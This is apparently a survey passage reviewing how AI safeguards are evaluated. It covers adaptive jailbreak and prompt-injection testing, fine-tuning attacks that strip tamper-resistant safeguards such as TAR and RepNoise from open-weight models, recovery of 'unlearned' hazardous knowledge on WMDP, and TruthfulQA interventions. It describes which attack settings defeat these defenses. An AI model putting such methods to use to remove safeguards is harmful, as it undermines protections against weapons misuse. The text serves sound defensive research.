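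The guard model's score depended heavily on the type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second method, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompt. This method used about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first and did worse against the undefended model and the other six safeguards, but it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first method. A larger budget for the first method alone could not have revealed this weakness.

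The experiment is limited to single-message attacks on two older models, each with about seven billion parameters. On the other model, Llama-2, the six-layer combination failed on 6.3% of attempts, more than the 1.3% predicted and the 5.3% for its best single layer. The automated judging was also imperfect, since one author who labeled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, found more successful attacks than the judges had.

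Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, are more optimistic about combining defenses. They compared 15 defenses and 19 published attacks under fixed query limits. Their most secure combination checks prompts with two filters, adds a safety reminder, and checks answers with three more filters. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on average, which would turn a rate of 80% into about 2%. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions were 100% and 96.3%, and the combination rejected about 8% of harmless prompts chosen to test for excessive refusals.

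These results show how well the combinations stop known attacks. Luo and Han took five attacks that worked well on undefended models and ran them against a shortlist of defenses, chosen for how little they lowered the quality of ordinary answers. They acknowledge that this selection may leave out attacks aimed at a particular defense, but argue that choosing attacks for each defense could look like cherry-picking and that running all 19 attacks against every defense would take too many resources. That is a good reason to use the same attacks when comparing defenses, but the 97.4% doesn't estimate how well the defenses would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

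The fixed attacks still separated useful defenses from useless ones. On its own, RPO reduced attack success by only 2.2% and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 16%, so its failure against adaptive attacks is unsurprising. PromptGuard reduced attack success by 54% with almost no loss of quality. Fixed attacks can therefore be used to rule out a bad defense with little effort, but not to show that a defense is secure.

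### Adaptive testing in 2026

Some researchers have since made adaptive attacks part of their standard tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defense, for up to 10 rounds. This is clearly better than using a fixed attack, but 10 rounds is not many. In the AgentDojo tests, the search typically needed 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro even when it had no defense, although the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

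Running a good adaptive attack remains difficult. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that earlier adaptive attacks are generally hard to compare with because they lack reproducible code. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defense against prompt injection, used an adaptive attack whose code had been released. For most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded even once, so it had no successes to learn from and could not improve. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims only that its defense resists static attacks. Researchers seeking a record score could have reported the same runs as an adaptive success rate of zero, and readers would have had trouble distinguishing that result from real robustness.

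Other researchers have studied defenses that do not depend on the model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a system that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only one that did not was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging, but checking for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether the user wanted to send an email or make a payment.

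Defenses such as CaMeL try to control an assistant's actions with rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them on all 629 AgentDojo attack cases with an attacker who knows the rules. The test would also count how often the system asks the user for approval, because an attacker who can't get past the rules may try to deceive the user instead. As of June 2026, the paper described it as unknown whether the near-zero attack success rates reported for these defenses would hold up against a strong adaptive attack.

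## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models

In the tests of October 2025, attackers could send a model any text but did not change the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, usually by *fine-tuning*, or continuing the finished model's training on new examples. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly based on a small batch of examples. Researchers had already found that a few steps can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

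Open weights also rule out most other protections. Whoever runs the model can leave out any filter or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the model once it's released. A safeguard therefore has to be in the weights and survive changes to them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a safeguard *durable* if nobody can remove it by changing the weights, or if doing so is much harder than usual. The paper adds that durable safeguards would be useful for private models too, since somebody could steal the weights and publish them.

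No developer can test every possible change to billions of weights, so a claim of durability needs to state its limits. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Researchers who build durable safeguards often state the limit as a number of fine-tuning steps.

### How TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning

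Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The method is mainly meant to stop a model from supplying knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons, even after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

TAR begins with an initial safeguard that pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo this. The second stage is a form of adversarial training, like the training that worked for image classifiers, except that the simulated attacks change the model's weights instead of its input. Tamirisa and colleagues repeat these steps 750 times:

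1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked model predicts other hazardous text.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would leave the model less confident, while preserving its behavior on ordinary text.

In symbols, they choose the weights θ to minimize

λ₁ × average over attacks [L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ),

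where L_TR is low when the attacked model is unsure what comes next in hazardous text, L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + d. They calculate the best correction for the shifted weights and apply it to the original ones.

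They also had to choose L_TR carefully. Making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible kept the attacker's prediction error high throughout the simulated attack. When they tried the more obvious choice of maximizing that error directly, the model learned to make it very large in the attacker's first few steps, but the attack soon recovered.

### Twenty-six attacks of 500 steps

Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, and ran each attack three times. The attacks differed in training data and settings, and lasted 500 steps by default. The score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge related to weapons. Random guessing gets 25%. The last column gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions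 without and with TAR, before any attack.

| Subject | No defense | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR was far better than the four methods it was compared with, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 to 13 points. Biology is the most informative test because the undefended model scored much higher on it than on the other subjects, so an attacker had more knowledge to recover.

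When one type of attack broke an earlier version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues added a short form of it to the training. Accuracy after the two full-length attacks of that type then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, which implies an average drop of about 8 points for the other 24, so the change also helped against other attacks. Even so, developers who respond to failures on their test attacks need a new set to measure how well the final version works.

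Tamirisa and colleagues also trained a version of TAR to keep refusing harmful requests, with more modest results. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, the TAR version was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. Circuit Breakers had the lowest rate before fine-tuning (1.4%) and the highest afterwards (84.8%).

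### Rerunning the attacks with small changes

Qi and colleagues posted the first version of their critique in December 2024, four months after the TAR paper appeared. They examined TAR and RepNoise, a safeguard by Rosati and colleagues that trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. Rosati and colleagues had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they acknowledged that some training settings could break the safeguard. Qi and colleagues used the released models and, like the original papers, considered only fine-tuning.

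Their smallest change was to run each attack five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. According to the TAR paper, two of the three attacks they repeated had left the model's biology score near chance, while the third had raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest of the five scores exceeded 60% for all three attacks. For RepNoise, they tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. At two of them, the most successful of the five runs produced almost as much harmful output as the same attack on the undefended model.

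The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were not misreported. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

Qi and colleagues also changed the training software. An error in the RepNoise code had made the attack train partly on the filler that pads short examples to a standard length. With a widely used training library, the attack worked more consistently and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also generally became more reliable. In addition, 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. That overlap could have made either the defense or the attack look more effective on new questions than it was.

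Next they varied the schedule that sets the learning rate over the course of an attack. The attack on TAR sometimes failed with one of the original schedules, but with their own schedule it consistently recovered most of the biology score, with no noticeable extra computation. They suspect that TAR's protection depended largely on attacks becoming unstable in the first few steps. If so, TAR resembled the broken image defenses that disrupted the attacker's search without removing the weakness.

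In one case, Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguard without fine-tuning. The standard test of hazardous knowledge compares the scores that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. They instead put the same questions to the first released version of TAR in the model's usual chat format and read the answer from its full reply. Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. A second version, released after they had finished testing the first, did not have this weakness.

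### An average over attacks, and damage to ordinary abilities

The original TAR paper had already reported that *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, largely defeated the safeguard. But only 2 of its 28 biology attacks were of this kind, and they had little effect on the headline result because the main results table gave the average instead of the worst case. Twenty of the 28 attacks used the same training data with different settings, so the attacks were less varied than their number suggests.

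Tamirisa and colleagues had used multiple-choice questions to measure how much TAR weakened a model's ordinary abilities. Qi and colleagues added tests that require longer answers, and checked whether the model trained with the second version of TAR still refused harmful requests.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
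| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

These figures favor TAR, because Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the better result for each test. The model often wrote nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". TAR nearly eliminated the model's ability to do school mathematics, but a reader who saw only the general-knowledge score would see a drop of about 11 points. TAR also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests in general, perhaps because the new training had weakened the model's earlier training to refuse.

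Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could restore much of what both safeguards were supposed to remove, which casts doubt on calling them *unlearning*. Not all harmless data has this effect. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

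### From 5,000 steps to hundreds

According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps. In a reply added to the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that the results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the examples. They explain that a software library had replaced their random settings with its own defaults, so the test attacks used only orders that had already appeared in TAR's training, an accidental form of overfitting to the test set.

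TAR's developers also traced its vulnerability to changes in question format to hazardous text in the data used to preserve ordinary abilities. They cleaned the data and trained new models. They maintain that TAR holds up consistently for 500 steps against nearly all of their 26 attacks, whatever the order. However, those attacks do not include the learning-rate schedule that worked reliably for Qi and colleagues, so the narrower claim still depends on attacks that TAR's developers chose.

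The two groups cooperated. The TAR paper thanks Qi, Wei, Carlini, Mittal and Henderson, who all co-wrote the critique, for useful discussions. The critique thanks Tamirisa, Bharathi and Mazeika in return, as well as Rosati. Most of its tests used the second version of TAR, at the developers' request.

A group under no pressure could have made the same error with the random settings. Competition for credit more plausibly explains why the main table gave a favorable average when the paper's own results included an attack that worked. But researchers in this field often report averages, and nobody has tested whether competition played a part here.

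*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap across the field, citing a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. According to *TamperBench*, the review observes that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while testing by other groups supports only several hundred. Casper is also an author of *TamperBench*, so the two papers are not independent sources for this observation.

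The number of attack steps is also a poor basis for comparing safeguards without the batch size and learning rate. In the longest RepNoise test, the attack went through 10,000 examples four at a time, which takes 2,500 steps. A 500-step attack on TAR with batches of 64 goes through 32,000 examples, counting repeats. The RepNoise attack had five times as many steps but used less than a third as many examples.

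### TamperBench: one set of attacks for 21 models

TamperBench applies the same attacks and scoring rules to each open-weight model it tests, much as RobustBench does for image classifiers. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defenses, including TAR and Circuit Breakers, and for these they used the weights the original developers released.

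They ran nine attacks on each model. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two use harmless examples to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it is running. An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, for 7,560 trials in all. The search addresses the problem Qi and colleagues found, because a defense that works only against a few particular settings is unlikely to survive it.

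A judge scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result for each pair, excluding any trial that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10% of its original value. Without this cap, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the ability test, down from 59%. A model with that much damage may agree to a harmful request but be unable to help much.

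Every model had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, including the five with defenses. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst case more than any other defense, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the ability test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL, which extends the idea behind Circuit Breakers, kept the model's abilities but lowered the worst case only from 0.88 to 0.87. It helped more against fine-tuning on harmless examples, lowering average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26.

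The cap is less dependable for the TAR model. Ten percent of its 18% score is 1.8 points, only slightly more than the standard error of about 1.6 points on the test's 560 questions. Chance could therefore affect which trials qualify, though less than these figures suggest, because the model answers the same questions before and after each attack. Taking the highest score from many trials also somewhat exaggerates the worst case, just as picking the best of twenty defenses exaggerates how well it works. Neither problem seems large enough to explain scores above 0.74 for all 21 models.

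### Defenses tuned for a weaker attacker

Badly chosen settings can weaken defenses as well as attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments in which they themselves applied seven defenses to three models, using the settings from the original papers. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered average harmfulness under deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

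They then searched for better settings for two of the defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, using a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. Against that attack, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 on every model with either defense, whatever the settings.

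The weaker attack is closer to what these defenses were designed for, and it may resemble what happens when a few harmful examples accidentally get into someone's training data. A defense that prevents such accidents could be worth having even if a determined attacker can remove it. Its developers would need to limit their claims to preventing accidents, as Qi and colleagues recommend.

### What a shared test suite leaves open

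TamperBench lets researchers compare defenses without wondering whether one group ran weaker attacks. It also makes it much harder for developers to hide that they chose attacks that favor their defense. Developers can still tune a defense to the nine attacks, as they could with AutoAttack. The search adjusts each attack's settings but does not create a new attack for a particular defense, so a good score would show only that the defense had passed a first test.

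The results also do not directly test TAR's main claim. TamperBench measured whether models answered harmful requests, while TAR's developers mainly wanted to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach. A model could agree to every request and still lack the knowledge to give a dangerous answer. Hossain and colleagues say their software can evaluate defenses that rely on a model's ignorance, but the paper does not study them.

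Larger models were no harder to tamper with in preliminary tests with 30 trials each, so model size is a smaller uncertainty. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised harmfulness to 0.86 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

The published scores are a poor measure of how much work a defense adds for the attacker. A safeguard that fails after 50 steps and one that fails after 5,000 can have the same worst-case score, even though the second might deter someone with little money or expertise. To check a claim like TAR's, testers would have to run the same search at several fixed budgets and report the smallest budget at which the safeguard fails.

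## Removing hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark

A model that has no dangerous knowledge can't share it, even if a user gets past its refusals. *Unlearning* means altering a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without the relevant text. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so researchers try to alter the existing one, and then need a way to tell whether the knowledge is gone.

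Many of them use WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers used to measure hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced both the test and an unlearning method. Other groups have since reported lower and lower accuracy on the test, which could mean that their models have forgotten the material or only that the models no longer show it.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

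WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Governments and AI companies had mostly tested for hazardous knowledge in private, so outside researchers had no common test for comparing ways to remove it. But publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about closely related topics instead, such as a single component of a cyberweapon.

The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. Developing the benchmark cost over $200,000.

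Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

A model with 64% accuracy answers about 52% of the questions without guessing, and one with 30% accuracy answers about 7%. These are rough estimates, because a model can also rule out some of the options and guess among the rest.

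Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They are more cautious about high scores, since a model might know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

### CUT and RMU

The WMDP paper first proposed an unlearning method called CUT, which a later version replaced with RMU. Both work much like Circuit Breakers, which came out a few months later and shares several authors with WMDP. They disrupt the model's internal representations of hazardous text (RMU pushes them towards random values) and keep those of harmless text close to the original model's.

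Li and colleagues called CUT state-of-the-art, but they had only just released the benchmark, and no other group had yet had a chance to report a score on it. Besides measuring the score, they tried to recover the knowledge with an automated attack and by examining the model's internal representations, but neither method recovered it.

A low WMDP score could have three causes. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights while the model fails to use it on questions of this kind. Or the training may have damaged the model so badly that it answers all sorts of questions poorly. To check for damage, researchers usually report accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. MMLU can't show whether the hazardous knowledge is gone or still in the weights.

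### How much of the score came back

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, September 2024) proposed a stricter standard. Under it, unlearning fails if anyone can find even one way to recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or if training on data with little or no connection to the removed topic brings the accuracy back.

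They tested three altered versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. The first was the RMU version that the WMDP team had released. They made the second with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and trained the third simply to refuse questions about the topic. They counted whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model could not lower its score by refusing. The third column gives the best result from five recovery methods.

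| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | Biology after recovery | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.1% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 57.3% | 49.7% |

The RMU model recovered everything it had lost. The method left the weights unchanged, so it could not have taught the model hundreds of answers, and the knowledge must have been in the model all along. In another test, which used only material from outside the hazardous topic, the RMU model reached 61.6%. In a larger version of that test, all three models recovered fully.

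RMU was also easier to reverse than training the model to refuse, although unlearning is supposed to offer more protection. Its advantage was that it did less harm to general knowledge.

The original checks on RMU were accurate. One of the five recovery methods examined the model's internal representations, much as Li and colleagues had done, and it too found almost nothing (a score of 31.8%). Another method, a modified version of the automated attack that had failed in the original paper, raised the score to 53.9%. As with JBShield, the failure of the first attack was poor evidence of how a modified version would perform.

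Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the unlearned model and to the original model or an equivalent. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private, and their own tests had shown that fine-tuning on the hazardous material brought the knowledge back. Someone who can only send text would find recovery harder, though according to Łucki and colleagues, Doshi and Stickland recovered a moderate amount of knowledge that way. RMU might therefore still be useful as one layer of protection for a private model. The evidence against it comes mainly from biology questions on one base model, because the cybersecurity scores had less room to fall and gave noisier results.

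### Requests that mix what to forget and what to keep

Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) explain why in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*: these benchmarks often fail to measure how forgetting some knowledge and keeping the rest interact. The benchmarks usually test the two with separate questions, but a real user might ask about both at once.

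*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters a lot. The experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, with prompts that each asked for both removed and retained facts. One version of NPO scored 0.80 for forgetting and 0.45 for general usefulness, but only 0.07 on these mixed prompts. The team's own method scored highest on them, at 0.25.

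### A record two points from guessing

Researchers continued to compete on accuracy. In September 2025, *OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) presented a method that alternates between increasing the model's error on the material to forget and repairing its performance on everything else. The paper claimed that this method balanced the two better than earlier methods. On WMDP biology, it reported an "unlearning efficacy" of 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for RMU.

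Efficacy here is one minus accuracy, so OFMU's score of 72.8% means that the model answered 27.2% of the questions correctly. It doesn't mean that OFMU removed 72.8% of the hazardous knowledge. A model that knows nothing and guesses would score 75%, and the original Zephyr-7B, with the 64.4% accuracy that Łucki and colleagues measured, would score 35.6%.

| Model | Accuracy | "Efficacy" | Share of answers known (k) |
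|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | 35.6% | 52.5% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| OFMU | 27.2% | 72.8% | 2.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 75% | 0% |

RMU had already closed about 91% of the gap between the original model's accuracy and random guessing, and OFMU closed 94%. The difference is about 19 of the 1,273 biology questions that Łucki and colleagues counted in WMDP. In their recovery tests, they raised the RMU model's accuracy by almost 35 percentage points.

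The improvement is also smaller than the differences between laboratories in RMU's scores. Four groups have reported biology accuracies ranging from 28.7% to 31.7% for RMU on Zephyr-7B. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe their gains as statistically significant, and their scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points over five runs, so OFMU would probably beat RMU again on the same questions in the same set-up. That doesn't show that OFMU erased more knowledge, although they attribute RMU's slightly lower efficacy to incomplete erasure.

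Their general-knowledge scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. They report 74.2% for the RMU model, far above the 57.1% that Łucki and colleagues found for RMU on the same base model. They describe the test as a subset of MMLU, so its questions may be easier.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri did not test whether anyone could recover the WMDP knowledge. They tried reworded questions, questions that need several steps of reasoning and questions in a second language, but only on TOFU. They knew of the earlier recovery results, because they cite Łucki and colleagues when criticizing methods that change only the prompt. Those results had been public for a year, so they did not need to invent a recovery test. Limited time or computing power might explain why they left one out. The usual results table for WMDP also has no column for recovery, so a group can claim the best score without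 running such a test.

### Scores below guessing

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, from November 2026, reports a biology accuracy of 24.8%, compared with 30.4% for RMU. This puts the new method, HGU, at the level of guessing, so a further drop would not mean that the model knew less.

Zhang and colleagues still treat lower scores as better. Their abstract's example of strong forgetting is an accuracy of 14.2%, from an additional task in which the model had to forget economics. On a test of only 100 questions, a model that guessed at random would score that low less than 1% of the time. A model that reliably does worse than chance may still contain information about the right answers, since it avoids them. Or the test may have counted refusals or garbled replies as wrong. In either case, the low score would not be good evidence that the model had forgotten economics.

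The reference model in the OFMU paper has the same problem. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe it as retrained and treat it as the gold standard. Its biology efficacy of 78.6% means an accuracy of 21.4%, which is about three standard errors below guessing on a test of 1,273 questions. The model is therefore an odd target for methods meant to produce ignorance.

Unlike the OFMU paper, the HGU paper includes recovery tests. The most successful attempt gave a recovery figure of 38.4% for HGU, 42.2% for the next best method and 53.6% for a version of NPO. The paper doesn't name the dataset or specify whether the figures are accuracies or shares of the lost knowledge. The dataset was probably WMDP, because the models' general-knowledge scores match those in the paper's WMDP results. The comparison leaves out RMU, the method that others had already shown to be reversible.

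Zhang and colleagues also measured how much retraining restored 90% of the original performance. It took 820 steps after HGU and 290 after the version of NPO. This result is more useful than another point of accuracy because it estimates how much work the method adds for an attacker, although 820 steps is not many.

HGU seems to hide knowledge by design. It leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds small "gates" that turn down about 1% of the neurons in each layer. When Zhang and colleagues restored the original signals in those neurons, 62.8% of the targeted behavior returned. They describe the method as "approximate" unlearning, which is fair. Other groups would have trouble repeating the recovery tests because the team has not released its code.

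### WMDP++: extraction tests and harmless neighbors

In a paper posted in August 2026, Diamant and colleagues proposed WMDP++, an extended benchmark that measures the highest accuracy reached in a set of attempts to extract the removed knowledge. It also includes 100 harmless *boundary questions* each for biology and cybersecurity, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. Few MMLU questions cover such subjects, so a model could lose most of its legitimate microbiology knowledge with little change in its MMLU score.

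GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions. A human expert checked those on cybersecurity, but Diamant and colleagues had no expert check the biology questions because it would have taken specialists too long. The unaltered models answered 96% to 100% of them correctly, which makes any damage easy to see but also means the questions may be easier than the "expert-level" label suggests.

The table shows the biology results for five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

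| Method | WMDP biology | After extraction | General knowledge | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO are almost tied on the standard test, but their scores are 32 points apart after extraction. Ranking by ordinary WMDP accuracy would put OrthoGrad ahead of ELM, although extraction recovered far more of the hazardous knowledge after OrthoGrad than after ELM.

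Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is by far the most robust of the five. The extraction scores support this, but the other two columns suggest that RMU resists extraction because it damages the model's general ability to answer questions. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B did no better than guessing on harmless biology and lost a third of its general-knowledge score. In cybersecurity, its general-knowledge score fell to 23%, which is also about the level of guessing.

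On Zephyr-7B, RMU did much less damage to general knowledge, and the MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%. But the model's score on the biology boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%, a loss that barely showed in the MMLU score.

The extraction score for that model was 36.4%, whereas Łucki and colleagues had recovered 64.7% from RMU on the same base model. Diamant and colleagues did not use the two recovery methods that had worked best in the earlier study, but they did use its modified automated attack, which had reached 53.9%. Different settings for training RMU or running the attack may explain their lower score. The score in WMDP++ is only the highest from the attempts they made, so a group that used it as the new target could still overestimate how much its model had forgotten.

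In one case, a model scored lower after the extraction attempts than when asked directly. Zephyr-7B altered with SimNPO scored 45.6% on the plain biology questions and 41.4% after extraction, so its true worst case is at least 45.6%. It kept the most harmless biology of any model in the study, with 67% on the boundary questions, but it also had the highest score of any altered model on the plain biology questions.

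## TruthfulQA and hallucination detectors

A system can score well on tests of truthfulness without knowing what is true. This is the opposite of the weakness in WMDP, where a model can score badly and still have the hazardous knowledge. TruthfulQA, from 2021, is the standard test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Several groups have used it to claim large gains in truthfulness, but others have found ways to do well on its multiple-choice versions without reading the questions. Some tests of *hallucination detectors*, which try to catch a model's false answers, have a related problem because they reward a detector for measuring answer length.

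### Questions that invite a misconception

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, the largest model tested, answered that you may develop arthritis. The paper calls this kind of answer an *imitative falsehood*. Language models learn to predict human writing, and many people have written that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, so a model that learns its training text better may repeat the mistake more often.

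Lin and colleagues wrote candidate questions for TruthfulQA, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one model family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong could have produced some of this pattern, for example by favoring odd phrasing that confuses large models. But larger models did better on questions that had the same phrasing and didn't involve a misconception, so the phrasing probably isn't the main reason.

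In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging it to be helpful, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a single human participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Another 37% of the model's answers were truthful but uninformative.

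TruthfulQA also had a multiple-choice version, which is easier to score. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers, and the tester calculates how likely the model is to produce each one. No model did significantly better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for *zero-shot* use, in which the model sees no TruthfulQA examples in training or in its prompt. They suspected that seeing examples would make a model look more truthful than it would be in real use.

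### Doubling the score of a small model

Many researchers used TruthfulQA examples anyway. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used them to look for signs of truth in a model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output alone to tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones. The best classifier was right 83.3% of the time, far more often than the model itself answered truthfully.

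They then selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted their outputs while the model was writing:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ,

where θ is a direction pointing from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α is the strength of the push. They settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15.

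In the headline result, the score of Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The abstract calls this score truthfulness, but it is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, but for a second model, Vicuna, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. A stronger intervention made models answer "I have no comment" more often.

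The data split was mostly sound. Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They chose the strength and the number of heads using 81 TruthfulQA questions, which apparently stayed in the final test. But choosing two settings on a tenth of the questions could not explain a doubling of the score.

The choice of baseline matters more. The headline compares Alpaca with and without the intervention. For LLaMA-7B, the model from which Alpaca was developed, Li and colleagues also tried other ways of using 5% of the questions:

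| Method on LLaMA-7B | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
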